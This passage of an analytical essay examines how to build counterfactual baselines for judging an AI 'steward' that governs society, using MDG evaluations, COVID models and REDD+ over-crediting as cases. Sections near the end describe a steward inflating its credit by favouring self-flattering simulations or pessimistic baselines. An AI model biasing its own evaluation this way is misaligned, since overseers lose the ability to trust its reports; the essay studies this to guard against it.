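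Across all developing countries, progress sped up on seven of the nineteen indicators, but on six of those seven it had sped up by 2000. Friedman repeated the analysis for the poorest countries alone, and again without the countries that influenced the results most. Only the burden of debt payments improved faster after 2000 in all four versions.

McArthur and Rasmussen (2017), in *Change of Pace*, think Friedman's question was too narrow. They describe an imaginary indicator whose progress slows in the early 1990s, picks up from 1995, and settles after 2005 at twice its old pace. Friedman's method would date the break to 1995 and count it as evidence against the goals, even though progress was faster after 2005 than ever before.

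The dates are also less exact than they look. Friedman acknowledges that many of the yearly figures are estimates that statisticians interpolated between surveys, and interpolation blurs sudden changes. When he dropped the most influential countries, the break in tuberculosis among the poorest countries moved from 1999, which is too early to be an effect, to 2001, which is possibly late enough.

McArthur and Rasmussen instead worked out how many people were better or worse off in 2015 than if the old trends had continued. The table compares their results for developing countries with Friedman's.

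| Indicator | Friedman's break | McArthur and Rasmussen's comparison with the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| Child mortality | Faster progress from 2000 | 8.8 to 17.3 million more children survived |
| HIV/AIDS | Prevalence: progress from 1997 | 8.7 million lives saved by treatment |
| Tuberculosis | Incidence: faster progress from 2000 | 3.1 million deaths averted |
| Mothers' deaths | Not tested | 0.4 to 0.6 million lives saved |
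| Drinking water | No change | 99 million fewer people with access |
| Sanitation | No change | 19 million more people with access |
| Undernourishment | Not tested | 169 million more people undernourished |
| Primary school | Not tested | 111 million more people completed it |
| Extreme poverty | Not tested | 471 million fewer people (by 2013) |
| Debt payments | Faster progress from 2001 | Not tested |

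The range for child mortality comes from the choice of baseline years. McArthur and Rasmussen extended the average trend of 1996–2001 to get the lower figure and the trend of the whole 1990s to get the higher one. They warn readers not to treat the range as a margin of error, because its ends are separate estimates based on different assumptions. Changing the baseline by a few years doubles the estimated number of children saved.

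They found that progress sped up most in sub-Saharan Africa and in low-income countries, and their journal version, McArthur and Rasmussen (2018), reports the same pattern. In both groups the yearly decline in child mortality rose by more than two percentage points on average. In Latin America the decline slowed, though from a better starting point. These results are fairly strong evidence against the view that nothing changed after 2000. They also help explain why Friedman found so little when he searched developing countries as a whole, though he doubted that analyzing Africa separately would have changed his conclusion much.

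McArthur and Rasmussen are careful not to claim that the goals caused the change. (McArthur discloses that he had managed the UN's advisory project on how to achieve the goals.) French (2016), in *Did the Millennium Development Goals Change Trends in Child Mortality?*, attributes the faster decline in child deaths to a burst of economic growth that happened to come at the same time, not to more healthcare.

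Some of Friedman's results fit French's explanation. Growth in output per worker accelerated in 1996, before the decline in child mortality did. Friedman also ran his model on nine control indicators unrelated to the goals, such as food production and lung cancer. Most showed no change in trend, but growth in household spending accelerated in about 2002.

McArthur and Rasmussen point out that if economic growth explained all the gains, it is unclear why child survival and schooling improved so much faster while access to water did not. Crediting foreign aid raises a similar question. Friedman grants that the goals may have sustained an acceleration that began earlier, or prevented a slowdown. An unbroken trend can't rule this out, because it would look the same whether the goals did nothing or prevented a slowdown.

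Even the observed outcome was uncertain. In 2010 the UN estimated that child mortality in developing countries had been 66 per 1,000 in 2009. By 2015 it had revised the 2009 figure to 58. In the steward example, a revision of that size would exceed every credit in the first table except the one from the frozen baseline.

### Taking over in a crisis

Part of Africa's acceleration was probably a recovery. Lange and Klasen point out that in the 1990s many African countries suffered civil wars, shrinking aid and the onset of mass deaths from AIDS. That decade's trend was abnormally bad, so using it as a baseline means assuming that the bad times would have lasted another fifteen years.

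Labour economists know a version of this as Ashenfelter's dip. In the 1970s Orley Ashenfelter noticed that people's earnings tend to drop shortly before they enter a training programme, often because they have just lost a job. Many of them would have seen their earnings recover without training. If we measure the change in earnings from the bottom of the dip, the programme looks more effective than it was.

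The same thing happens when chance alone is responsible. An unusually bad period is usually followed by one closer to normal, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Lange and Klasen measured how strong it is for child mortality. Using data from 132 countries since 1960, they predicted the yearly decline over five years from the decline over the previous five:

next decline = 1.4% + 0.588 × last decline

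When the pace of decline is unusually fast or slow, about 40% of its gap from the long-run average of 3.4% closes every five years. If the past pace continued unchanged, the equation's constant would be 0 and its multiplier 1. The equation explains only a third of the variation in later declines, so most of the variation in the next five years' pace could not be predicted from the previous five.

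This is enough to make an evaluator credit a steward that does nothing. Suppose the handover follows five bad years in which child mortality fell by only 1% a year. The equation predicts annual declines of 2.0%, 2.6% and 2.9% over the next three five-year periods, which bring mortality from 36 to 24.8. An evaluator who extends the 1% trend gets a baseline of 31.0 and credits the steward with the difference of 6.2. If the handover had followed five excellent years, with a decline of 6% a year, the error would be reversed. The equation would lead to 18.7 and the extended trend to 14.6, so the evaluator would blame a steward that changed nothing for a shortfall of 4.0.

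She can correct for this by using the equation as her baseline, but then she has to decide what counts as normal. For sub-Saharan Africa alone, Lange and Klasen's long-run average is 2.5% a year instead of 3.4%. With the African equation, the false credit after the bad years is 4.1 instead of 6.2.

The same thing happens with economic growth. Lange and Klasen cite Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers, who blame regression to the mean for many of the great errors in economic forecasting over the past half-century. Growth rates are even less persistent than the decline in child deaths seems to be, yet people often assume that a boom or a slump will last.

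The error is likely to favour an AI steward. People may be more willing to hand over their government during a war, a depression or an epidemic than when they are content with it. If so, handovers will tend to come at low points, and the years that follow will tend to be better whoever is in charge. Some of the recovery may still be the steward's doing, since a competent government can end a crisis sooner. To estimate that part, the evaluator would need to know how quickly countries in similar trouble recovered under human governments.

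### How far ahead a forecast can reach

The effect of a small error in the estimated rate of progress grows with time. Suppose the evaluator believes that people would have reduced child mortality by 3% a year, but could be wrong by one percentage point in either direction.

| Years after the handover | Baseline at 4% a year | Baseline at 2% a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29.4 | 32.5 | 1.1 |
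| 15 | 19.5 | 26.6 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 4.7 | 13.1 | 2.8 |

Child mortality can't fall below zero, which limits the error from extending its trend, but income has no upper limit. After a century, income per person is 2.7 times its starting level if it grows by 1% a year, and 19 times if it grows by 3%. Both rates are plausible for a world that people govern, so if income grew eightfold under a steward, it could be about three times what it would have been under people, or less than half.

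Better methods only partly narrow this range. Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson built a model to forecast income per person a hundred years ahead, using 118 years of data from 113 countries. Pooling the countries' data produced tighter forecasts than using each country's history alone, but the range of possible growth paths was still very wide.

The extrapolated baseline is most reliable in the first few years, when the steward has had little time to achieve anything. Schools, medical research and new institutions can take decades to produce results, and by then almost any outcome would fall inside the baseline's prediction interval. In the long run, the evaluator can still detect only extreme outcomes, such as a collapse in life expectancy or an income far above anything the historical record makes plausible.

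### Whether to count AI progress before the handover

A society that is about to hand power to an AI will probably have been using AI for some time, and its indicators may already show the effects. Suppose that child mortality fell by 3% a year for a long time, then by 4% a year in the five years before the handover, when doctors and health ministries had good AI tools. The evaluator has to decide whether to extend the 3% trend or the 4% trend.

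Which trend she should extend depends on which world she wants to compare with. Extending the 3% trend approximates the world without advanced AI, and gives a baseline of 22.8 and a credit of +2.8. Extending the 4% trend comes closer to the human-led baseline, and gives a baseline of 19.5 and a credit of −0.5.

Even that may be too generous to the steward, because the tools would presumably have kept improving. If the yearly decline had risen to 5% and then 6%, at intervals of five years, the baseline would be 16.7 and the credit −3.3. But five years of data are far too few to establish that progress was accelerating. The recent gain might also have been luck, in which case the decline would have slowed again through regression to the mean. A shorter window better reflects how the world has just changed, but it gives a noisier estimate than a longer one.

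An earlier trend is a poor baseline when a new technology arrives at about the same time as the policy, as happened with AIDS treatment. The main international programmes that brought antiretroviral drugs to poor countries began only in the early 2000s. McArthur and Rasmussen had no reliable treatment figures for the 1990s, so they used the 2000–2002 trend as their baseline. Treatment saved 8.7 million lives, but a trend from two years when few people had the drugs is almost no evidence of how many would have received them without the goals.

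A handover would raise the same problem more severely. People would consider handing over their decisions only once AI had become extremely capable, so the new capability and the change of government could easily come within a year or two of each other. If child mortality then fell sharply, the capability might be responsible, and people with equally capable AI advisers might have achieved just as much. Extending the earlier trend cannot separate two causes that begin together, whatever window or curve the evaluator chooses. To estimate what people would have achieved with such advisers, the evaluator needs some model of how people would have used them.

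## Simulating the world without the steward

To separate causes that a trend combines, the evaluator can build a model, in equations or a computer program, of how those causes produce the indicator. She runs the model with every known cause included and checks the result against what happened. Then she replaces the steward with human government and runs the model again to get the counterfactual baseline.

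A model must reproduce real history before anyone should trust its simulation of a world without the steward. But two models can reproduce the same history and still disagree about what would have happened without one of its causes. They disagree most when the rest of the system would have reacted to that cause's absence, as people do.

### One planet, run twice

Climate scientists have the most experience with this method, and they too have only one world to study. They simulate the climate since the nineteenth century both with all known influences and with only the natural ones, mainly the sun and volcanoes. According to the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the Earth's surface warmed by about 1.06°C between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019. Simulations show about that much warming when they include human influences and hardly any when they don't. The panel's best estimate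 is that people caused practically all of the warming.

It is harder to say what caused a single heatwave, since heatwaves also happened before anyone burned coal. In 2003 the physicist Myles Allen proposed asking how much emissions had changed the risk. The measure that climate scientists use is the fraction of attributable risk:

FAR = 1 − P₀/P₁

P₁ is the probability of the event in the world as it is, and P₀ is its probability in the simulated world without the cause. The fraction of attributable risk (FAR) is 1 − P₀/P₁. Suppose 500 of 10,000 simulated summers exceed some temperature with emissions and 100 of 10,000 do without them. Then P₁ is 5%, P₀ is 1%, and FAR is 0.8. Over the long run, four in five summers that hot are due to emissions. Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Myles Allen applied this method to Europe's deadly summer of 2003 and found that human influence had very likely at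 least doubled the risk, which corresponds to a FAR of at least 0.5.

FAR doesn't measure how much of the heat came from emissions. After the Russian heatwave of 2010, one team concluded that it was mainly natural, and another that it probably would not have happened without global warming. Friederike Otto and colleagues showed in 2012 that both could be right. Warming had added only a little to the temperature, but it had roughly tripled the chance of passing the threshold, which makes FAR about two-thirds.

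A steward could likewise make every recession only slightly deeper and still make a severe one much more likely. If severe recessions occur in 25% of decades under the steward and would have occurred in 10% under people, FAR is 0.6. (Crediting it with catastrophes that never occurred takes the same two probabilities, usually with less evidence for either.)

Scientists trust the run without emissions because the same physical laws hold in both worlds. They can measure in a laboratory how much infrared radiation carbon dioxide absorbs, and weather forecasters test many of the models' other equations every day. Volcanic eruptions also test the models. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in June 1991, James Hansen's team at NASA correctly predicted that the haze would cool the planet by about half a degree.

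People have been harder to predict than the atmosphere. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global warming published between 1970 and 2007, and found that 10 were consistent with the warming that followed. The projections were based on assumptions about future greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate, which depended largely on guesses about what people would emit. When Hausfather's team corrected for those assumptions, 14 of the projections were consistent with the warming.

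### The ozone layer without a treaty

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Paul Newman and colleagues later simulated the "world avoided", a world without these limits where production grew by 3% a year. By 2020 that world had lost 17% of its ozone, and by 2065 it had lost two-thirds. The ultraviolet radiation that burns skin had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

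The chemistry is well tested. Scientists have measured the reactions in laboratories, and in 1987 aircraft over Antarctica found high levels of a chlorine compound exactly where ozone was low. But no model predicted the ozone hole before its discovery in 1985, because they all left out reactions on the surface of polar clouds. Even when the system is physical, a model can lack an important mechanism without anyone noticing until the world changes enough to reveal it.

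The 3% growth rate is a much weaker assumption, because it requires people to keep making more CFCs every year while most of the ozone layer disappears. Americans had begun to give up CFC spray cans in the 1970s, and their government banned most of them in 1978, nine years before the treaty. The simulation shows how dangerous unlimited production would have been, but its figure for 2065 almost certainly overstates what the treaty achieved, because people would have acted before then even without it.

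### Deaths without vaccines

Modellers faced a similar problem, on a scale of months, with the COVID-19 vaccines. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) simulated the epidemic in 185 countries and territories. *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination during 2020-2024* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2024) made a simpler calculation for the whole world. A medical journal published the paper in July 2025 (HealthDay, 2025).

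| | Watson and colleagues | Ioannidis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2020 to December 2021 | Start of vaccination to October 2024 |
| Method | An epidemic model, run with and without vaccines | A product of a few numbers for each age group |
| Infection without vaccines | People mix as much as they did with vaccines | 20% of vaccinated people would have caught the virus by November 2021, and everyone later |
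| Deaths averted | 14.4 million (from reported deaths) or 19.8 million (from excess deaths) | 2.5 million (range 1.4 to 4.0 million) |

The two results look closer than they are because they cover different periods. Ioannidis and his colleagues attribute 57% of their 2.5 million to the time after the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021. That leaves about 1.1 million for roughly the period that Watson and colleagues studied, so the gap over comparable periods is about thirteenfold.

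To build their baseline, Watson and colleagues first worked out how fast the virus must have been spreading in each country to produce the deaths that occurred. They measured this as the number of people an average case would infect if nobody were immune, which rises when people mix more. They then removed the vaccines and left this number unchanged.

But people mixed more in 2021 partly because they had vaccines. Countries such as Britain lifted their restrictions once most adults were vaccinated, and in the simulation an unvaccinated Britain lifts them too. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that they found the largest benefits in countries that vaccinated and reopened at the same time. They didn't adjust for this because they thought it was too difficult to predict how governments and the public would have responded.

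A comparison with the pandemic's first year shows how large the assumption is. The excess-death figures imply about 6.4 million deaths before vaccination began, and 31.4 million in the following twelve months if there had been no vaccines. The figures based on reported deaths rise from 1.8 million to 18.1 million. The more dangerous Delta variant would explain part of this rise. Still, it is hard to believe that unvaccinated people would have gone out as freely as vaccinated people did while five or ten times as many people were dying as in the first year.

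If people without vaccines had stayed at home, fewer of them would have died, and the vaccines would be credited with saving fewer lives. But people would also have lost another year of school and work. The vaccines let them stop taking such precautions, and a count of deaths leaves out that benefit. An evaluator whose baseline lets people adapt should therefore also record what they would have lost by adapting.

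Ioannidis and colleagues avoided simulating an epidemic. For each age group they calculated

lives saved = people vaccinated × share who would have been infected × death rate if infected × vaccine effectiveness

For people over 70 living outside care homes, before Omicron, the last three numbers are 20%, 1.8% and 75%. Vaccinating a million of them before they had caught the virus would save 2,700 lives. With all three numbers at the top of their estimated ranges (40%, 2.3% and 85%), the result is 7,820 lives, and with all three at the bottom (10%, 1.3% and 40%), it is 520. Because the numbers are multiplied together, moderate disagreements about each one can produce a fifteenfold difference in the result.

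Even the top figure is only about three times the central one. Watson and colleagues also counted unvaccinated people who escaped infection because others were vaccinated, but this effect accounts for only about a fifth of the lives saved in their excess-death estimate. Most of the gap must therefore come from assumptions outside the ranges that Ioannidis and his colleagues considered. They suspect that the earlier model made infection too deadly, especially for old people, and used vaccine effectiveness measured soon after injection, before protection faded. EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination* quotes Ioannidis describing the earliest estimates as "2021 speculations".

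His own 20% is also a guess about how careful people would have been. CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* reports a third estimate, based on recorded deaths from all causes in 141 countries. It suggests that Watson's total is too high and that Ioannidis's may be too low. All three estimates put the number of lives saved by vaccines above a million, which is enough to call the vaccines a success but wouldn't be enough to rank them against another policy that saved five million.

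Watson and colleagues' 95% interval for the deaths averted by COVID-19 vaccines runs from 13.7 to 15.9 million. It is this narrow because it covers uncertainty about the rate of spread and the vaccines' effectiveness, but is calculated on the assumption that people would have behaved the same way without vaccines. An evaluator who reported only that kind of interval for a steward would greatly overstate the certainty of her estimate.

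### Deaths without lockdowns

Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, worked backwards from deaths in eleven countries to estimate how fast the virus had spread that spring. Each infected person infected about 3.8 others at first, but an average of only 0.66 by 4 May. They estimated that lockdowns had cut transmission by 81%, and that all government measures together had averted 3.1 million deaths.

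In the model, the rate of spread could change only on a day when a government introduced a measure. If people had begun to avoid restaurants a week earlier out of fear, the model would still have credited a measure with the slower spread. The counterfactual then kept the rate at its starting level for the whole period, as if nobody would have reacted to full hospitals without a government order.

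Small differences in behaviour lead to large differences in cases because infections multiply. At 3.8 new infections per case, one case leads to 792 in the fifth round of infection, about a month later. If worried people had cut the figure to 2 on their own, one case would lead to 32 in that round.

Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged most of this themselves. They called the counterfactual "illustrative only" and expected it to overstate deaths, since people would have changed their behaviour without government measures. They also noted that the model ignored the extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals, which would make it understate the toll. These caveats were soon lost. In Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*, Flaxman says that the measures "have saved about 3.1 million lives". The Belgian state reportedly cited the paper in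 a legal case as evidence that its policy had saved 120,000 lives, according to *The coronavirus response*. An AI steward could defend its record in the same way, using a simulation in which humans remain passive without it.

In a commentary on the paper, Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020) objected that transmission also falls when people voluntarily change their behaviour and when fewer people are left to infect. The point about voluntary change is much stronger than the second point, which probably describes a minor factor. Flaxman and colleagues estimated that only about 4% of the population had caught the virus, and a large Spanish survey closely matched their figure for Spain.

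Sweden was the only one of the eleven countries without a lockdown, yet transmission fell below one new infection per case there too. The model could fit this because the last measure in each country could have its own effect. When critics reran the code, it attributed a 71% reduction in transmission to the ban on public events in Sweden, but almost no reduction to the same ban in the other ten countries. When they labelled a different Swedish measure as the last, the model attributed the reduction to that one instead. It fitted the Swedish deaths well in each case, so a good fit couldn't show which measure had worked, or whether any had.

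*Effect Estimates of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions are Non-Robust and Highly Model-Dependent* compares an Imperial College model that explains the epidemic by government measures with another that explains it by how much people moved around.

The researchers answered part of the criticism by letting lockdowns have a completely separate effect in each country, and the effects were still large everywhere. Flaxman and his co-author Samir Bhatt defended their view in *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021), a post on the Columbia statistics blog, in response to a question about a different study that found no clear benefit from compulsory stay-at-home orders. Flaxman said that after so many second and third lockdowns the effects were visible to the naked eye, for instance in Ireland, and that failing to find an effect in noisy data doesn't show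 that there is none. Bhatt agreed that the difference between compulsory and voluntary measures was very important, but thought the available data could hardly settle the question without surveys of what people actually did.

Flaxman is probably right that lockdowns had some effect. But governments impose lockdowns when infections surge, and a surge also frightens the public, so a fall that starts in the week of a lockdown may be due to both the lockdown and the fear. According to the blog post, ordering people to stay at home may also change very little if they are already doing so.

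### Putting people into the model

The economist Robert Lucas warned in 1976 that a relationship economists estimate under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their plans when the policy changes. The physical behavior of carbon dioxide doesn't change with policy, but an evaluator of a steward has to predict how people would have acted with powerful AI advisers and full responsibility for the results. Her data come from people who lacked one or the other.

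For child mortality alone, an evaluator would have to model how families and clinics would have adapted to a new disease, how soon laboratories would have found a vaccine, and whether voters would have replaced a government that ran its hospitals badly. No one has tested a model of civilization that does all this.

In 1971 the engineer Jay Forrester published a computer model of world population, industry, pollution and natural resources, in which civilization declined during the twenty-first century. A year later Robert Boyd added a variable for technology, with the effects that optimists expected it to have, and the decline disappeared. A steward that took over in 1971 would have appeared to save humanity when compared with Forrester's model, but might have appeared to fail when compared with Boyd's.

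The problem gets worse with time. Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands*, warn that estimates for pandemic measures become hard to interpret over long periods, as immunity grows, new variants appear and measures interact. The pandemic lasted only a few years, and a steward's effects may have to be estimated over much longer periods.

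Some modellers have simulated a period as long as a steward might govern. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* estimates that vaccination programmes averted 154 million deaths between 1974 and 2024, about 94 million of them from measles. This is a relatively easy case because a vaccine acts on a known disease and doctors can measure how well it works. Even so, modellers must judge how deadly measles would have been in 2020 for unvaccinated children who were better fed and closer to a hospital than children in 1974. For a steward that makes most of a society's decisions, nearly every part of the model would require such a judgement.

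### Simulated people

AI may help simulate what older models leave out. Researchers can give a language model a description of a person and ask it how that person would respond. By doing this for enough people, they could in principle simulate a whole society without a steward.

Early tests of simulating individual people have had mixed results. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. In 2024 they reported that the simulations predicted people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Another team, including Tianyi Peng and Olivier Toubia, ran 19 new studies in 2025 on real people and their digital twins. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was only about 0.2.

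A baseline depends more on averages than on individuals, and language models have predicted averages better. Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the effects in 70 American survey experiments, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. But a typical survey experiment takes minutes, so these results don't show whether a model can predict slower changes, such as people founding companies, starting protest movements or raising children who disagree with them.

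Peng and Toubia's team also found that the digital twins' answers varied less than people's. This could matter a lot over decades, because inventions and reforms often start with a few unusual people. A simulated society with too few of them might stagnate when a real one would not, and the steward would then get credit for progress that people would have made without it.

Simulations in which the artificial people interact have had weaker tests. A 2025 review by Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg found that researchers often judged them by whether the behaviour looked believable. Such simulations are also hard to test on the past. A language model used to simulate Chile from 1973 has been trained on text about Pinochet, so it may reproduce the right history instead of predicting it. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1973, but that would leave much less training data.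 Or they could publish predictions for many countries and check them ten years later.

The AI advisers in the human-led baseline should be easier to simulate than the people. They are software, so the evaluator could run the real advisers inside the simulation and would need to model only the people.

### Relying on the steward's own model

After a handover, the most capable simulator available might well be the steward. If it produced the baseline, it would be evaluating its own performance. For example, the index of how well people live might be 120 under the steward, when it would have been 125 in a human-led world. If the steward's simulation put the human-led world at 114, the steward would be credited with a gain of 6 when it had actually caused a loss of 5.

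The steward could bias the simulation without lying. Many versions of a model will fit the past about equally well, as the Swedish case showed, and the steward could sincerely prefer one in which people do badly without it. It would also learn about human government mostly from people who had stopped practising it. If its model were too complex for anyone to check, the evaluator would have to trust the steward before she could use the model to judge whether it deserved trust.

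She can ask it for predictions that people can check, such as next year's death rates in places that humans still govern, if there are any. But a model can forecast a single year well and still be wrong about thirty years of reform and invention. She should also commission models from independent groups, as climate scientists do, using AI systems from different developers. Agreement among them would be only partly reassuring, since systems trained on much the same text may share errors. Disagreement is easier to use. If equally well-tested models put the human-led world between 110 and 130, the steward's credit lies between −10 and +10, whichever model the steward prefers.

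## How a pessimistic baseline inflates the steward's credit

When well-tested models disagree about how people would have fared, somebody has to choose a baseline, and the lower it is, the better the steward looks. Take an indicator for which higher is better. Let Y be the observed outcome, B the value there would really have been without the steward, and B̂ the evaluator's estimate of B. Then

Y − B̂ = (Y − B) + (B − B̂)

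The left side is the measured credit. On the right, Y − B is the true credit, and B − B̂ is the amount by which the evaluator set the baseline too low. She knows Y and B̂ but never sees B, so she can't tell how much of the measured credit is real.

The table compares two invented stewards of similar societies, in which people would have brought the index of how well they live to 125.

| | Accurate baseline | Pessimistic baseline |
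|---|---|---|
| Observed outcome (Y) | 130 | 120 |
| True baseline (B) | 125 | 125 |
| Estimated baseline (B̂) | 125 | 110 |
| True credit (Y − B) | +5 | −5 |
| Baseline error (B − B̂) | 0 | +15 |
| Measured credit (Y − B̂) | +5 | +10 |

The steward in the last column leaves people worse off than they would have been under their own government, yet it gets twice as much credit as the other steward. Honest mistakes in choosing the baseline would sometimes favour a steward and sometimes count against it, so they would partly cancel out over many evaluations. Errors won't cancel out if the people who choose the baseline gain from a low one.

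### Forest projects paid against their own forecasts

The best measurements of this error come from forest carbon projects. A REDD+ project (short for "reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation") protects an area of tropical forest and earns one carbon credit for every tonne of carbon dioxide it keeps out of the air. Companies buy the credits to offset their own emissions.

The number of credits depends on how much forest would have disappeared without the project. In the first generation of projects, developers forecast this themselves using a method the certifier had approved, and an outside auditor checked the result. A pessimistic baseline here is a forecast of too much deforestation, which gave developers more credits to sell.

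In *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (2020), West, Börner and colleagues compared the forecasts of 12 projects with synthetic controls. They built each control from rural properties in a land registry, weighted to reproduce the project area's past deforestation, and then recorded how much forest those properties lost while the project ran. Only four of the project areas consistently lost less forest than their controls. Only one of them, Maísa, showed a difference larger than placebo tests produced by chance, and even there nearly 40% of the 50,000 credits may not have matched any real reduction in emissions.

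Eleven of the 12 baselines assumed that past deforestation would continue. But between 2004 and 2012 deforestation fell sharply across the Brazilian Amazon, largely because of government policy, so the projects could claim credits for a decline that was happening anyway. The exception was Suruí, an indigenous territory, where the developers modeled how the local people and forest affect each other. Their forecast was lower than the deforestation in the project's synthetic control.

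West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, extended the test to Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. This time the donors were circles of land in the same country as each project, with similar deforestation around them before the project began. According to Inside Climate News' *Carbon Offsets to Reduce Deforestation Are Significantly Overestimating Their Impact*, the published version found some evidence of reduced deforestation in eight of 26 projects. Eighteen projects had released enough information for the researchers to check their credits. Those projects had expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, of which only 5.4 million (6.1%) corresponded to real reductions.

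None of these six countries had cut deforestation as Brazil had, so a change in national policy could not explain the gap. West and colleagues suggest that some developers relied on alarming past trends that no longer applied, and that baselines stayed fixed for ten years even if conditions changed. They also suggest that some developers may have inflated their baselines on purpose.

### The certifier's reply and the later evidence

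Verra, which certified the projects, called both studies "patently unreliable". It objected that the researchers had matched forests on physical features, such as slope and distance to towns, and had left out farming practices and other economic causes of deforestation. It argued that many of the donor areas faced no serious threat and so made the baseline too low. In its *Response to New West et al. Study in Science Magazine* (2023), it also objected that 24 projects were too few to judge all 93 on its register.

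Verra preferred a study by Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, who matched small plots of forest inside 40 projects with similar plots outside. They found less deforestation in 34 of the projects and an overall reduction of 47% in the first five years. Their conclusions agreed with those of West and colleagues for only five of the 12 Brazilian projects.

This is a good defence of the projects but not of their baselines. In Guizar-Coutiño's study, protected forests lost about 0.2% of their area a year, against 0.4% for the matched plots. Such a project would have halved deforestation, but if its developers had forecast a loss of 1.2%, they would receive credits for a reduction of 1.0 percentage points, five times the true reduction of 0.2. Verra stressed that it issues credits only after a project has delivered its reductions, but it calculates those reductions by subtracting the observed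 deforestation from the forecast that critics disputed.

Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), one of whom sat on a Verra advisory group, made a more damaging criticism of the 2023 study in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. For a rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of Congo that lay entirely inside a logging concession, three of the four donor areas were savanna and none of the donor land was in a concession. When Mitchard and colleagues applied stricter tests of how well the synthetic controls had tracked the projects before they began, 24 of 30 failed. Leaving out one step in selecting donors reversed the result for seven projects. One Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its control to 2,500 hectares more.

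They also objected to the satellite data. If the satellites detect a share d of real deforestation and wrongly report a share f of intact forest as lost, then

measured difference = true difference × (d − f)

One study estimated d at 0.19 and f at 0.08 in the drier parts of Africa, so a project that stopped all deforestation there would seem to have stopped only 11% of it. For wet tropical forests, the understatement is 17% according to the data providers' own figures.

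This makes the 2023 findings on individual projects unreliable. The overall conclusion is harder to dismiss, because correcting the two calculation mistakes that Mitchard and colleagues found raises the share of genuine credits only from 6.1% to 9.8%.

*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations of 44 projects, including the evaluation that Verra preferred. West and Guizar-Coutiño are among the co-authors, so the paper is not an outside assessment. Deforestation was lower than in the controls in 36 of the 44 projects, but the difference was statistically significant in only 12. Together, the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95% interval 5.4 to 26.5). A few large projects account for much of this, and without the nine largest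 the ratio is about 4. Three projects had claimed too little. Eight had lost more forest than their controls but still reported a reduction. Similarly, an AI steward might report a credit when the outcome was worse than it would have been without the steward.

Swinfield and colleagues also tested the complaint about satellites. In the project areas, the satellite maps they used detected more deforestation than the developers' maps, 0.26% a year against 0.17%. Developers rarely published deforestation rates for the reference areas, the land they had used to estimate the threat to their forests, so Swinfield and colleagues couldn't make the same check there.

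Swinfield and colleagues traced the sources of the inflation for 17 projects. The median project claimed to have saved 0.95% of its forest a year, but independent estimates put the saving at 0.18%, so roughly 0.18 percentage points were true credit and 0.77 were baseline error. A large part of the error came from the choice of reference areas, which were easier to reach and less densely forested than the projects. One project in Peru was an average of 25.5 hours' travel from the nearest healthcare, a rough measure of remoteness, while its reference area was 13.8 hours away. An even larger part came from the models that developers used to project deforestation, though the researchers warn that the split between these two sources is very uncertain.

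*Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), whose results are among the six, covers 52 projects in 12 countries. Only 19% of the projects met their reported targets, according to Down To Earth's *Only 19% of REDD+ tropical forest offsets meet targets*.

The forest projects are only an analogy for an AI steward, since a forest has no government and a steward may have nothing to sell. But those projects had approved methods, outside auditors and an outcome visible by satellite, and their baselines still inflated the total about tenfold. Someone evaluating a steward would have less data and probably face more pressure.

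### Colonial rule and assumed stagnation

Rulers claimed credit against pessimistic baselines long before carbon offsets existed. Defenders of European rule in Africa often point to the railways, hospitals and schools that existed at independence but not in 1880. That comparison assumes that Africans would otherwise have built none of them in those eighty years.

The credit depends heavily on the assumed baseline. Suppose income per person rose by 30% over 75 years of colonial rule. If the baseline is stagnation, the colonial government gets credit for the whole 30%. If income would have grown by 0.35% a year without colonial rule, the government gets no credit. At 0.5% a year, income would have risen by 45%, so there is a shortfall.

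Leander Heldring and James Robinson, in *Colonialism and Economic Development in Africa* (2012), avoid a single baseline for the continent. They divide the colonies south of the Sahara into three groups and ask what would probably have happened in each:

- Some colonies, such as Rwanda, coincided with a centralized African state. Heldring and Robinson think such states would have gone on developing, and that colonial rule blocked this and made local rulers less accountable to their people.
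- In colonies of white settlement, such as Kenya and Zimbabwe, Europeans seized land and made many Africans poorer, so even a baseline of stagnation gives little credit for African living standards.
- The remaining colonies had no central state covering most of their territory. Here the alternative is hardest to guess, and the case for colonial rule is probably at its strongest.

They conclude that colonialism probably harmed development in all three groups, once its effects after independence are included. Like any conclusion here, theirs depends on a judgement of what was plausible, but they state their baselines openly, so a reader can dispute each one.

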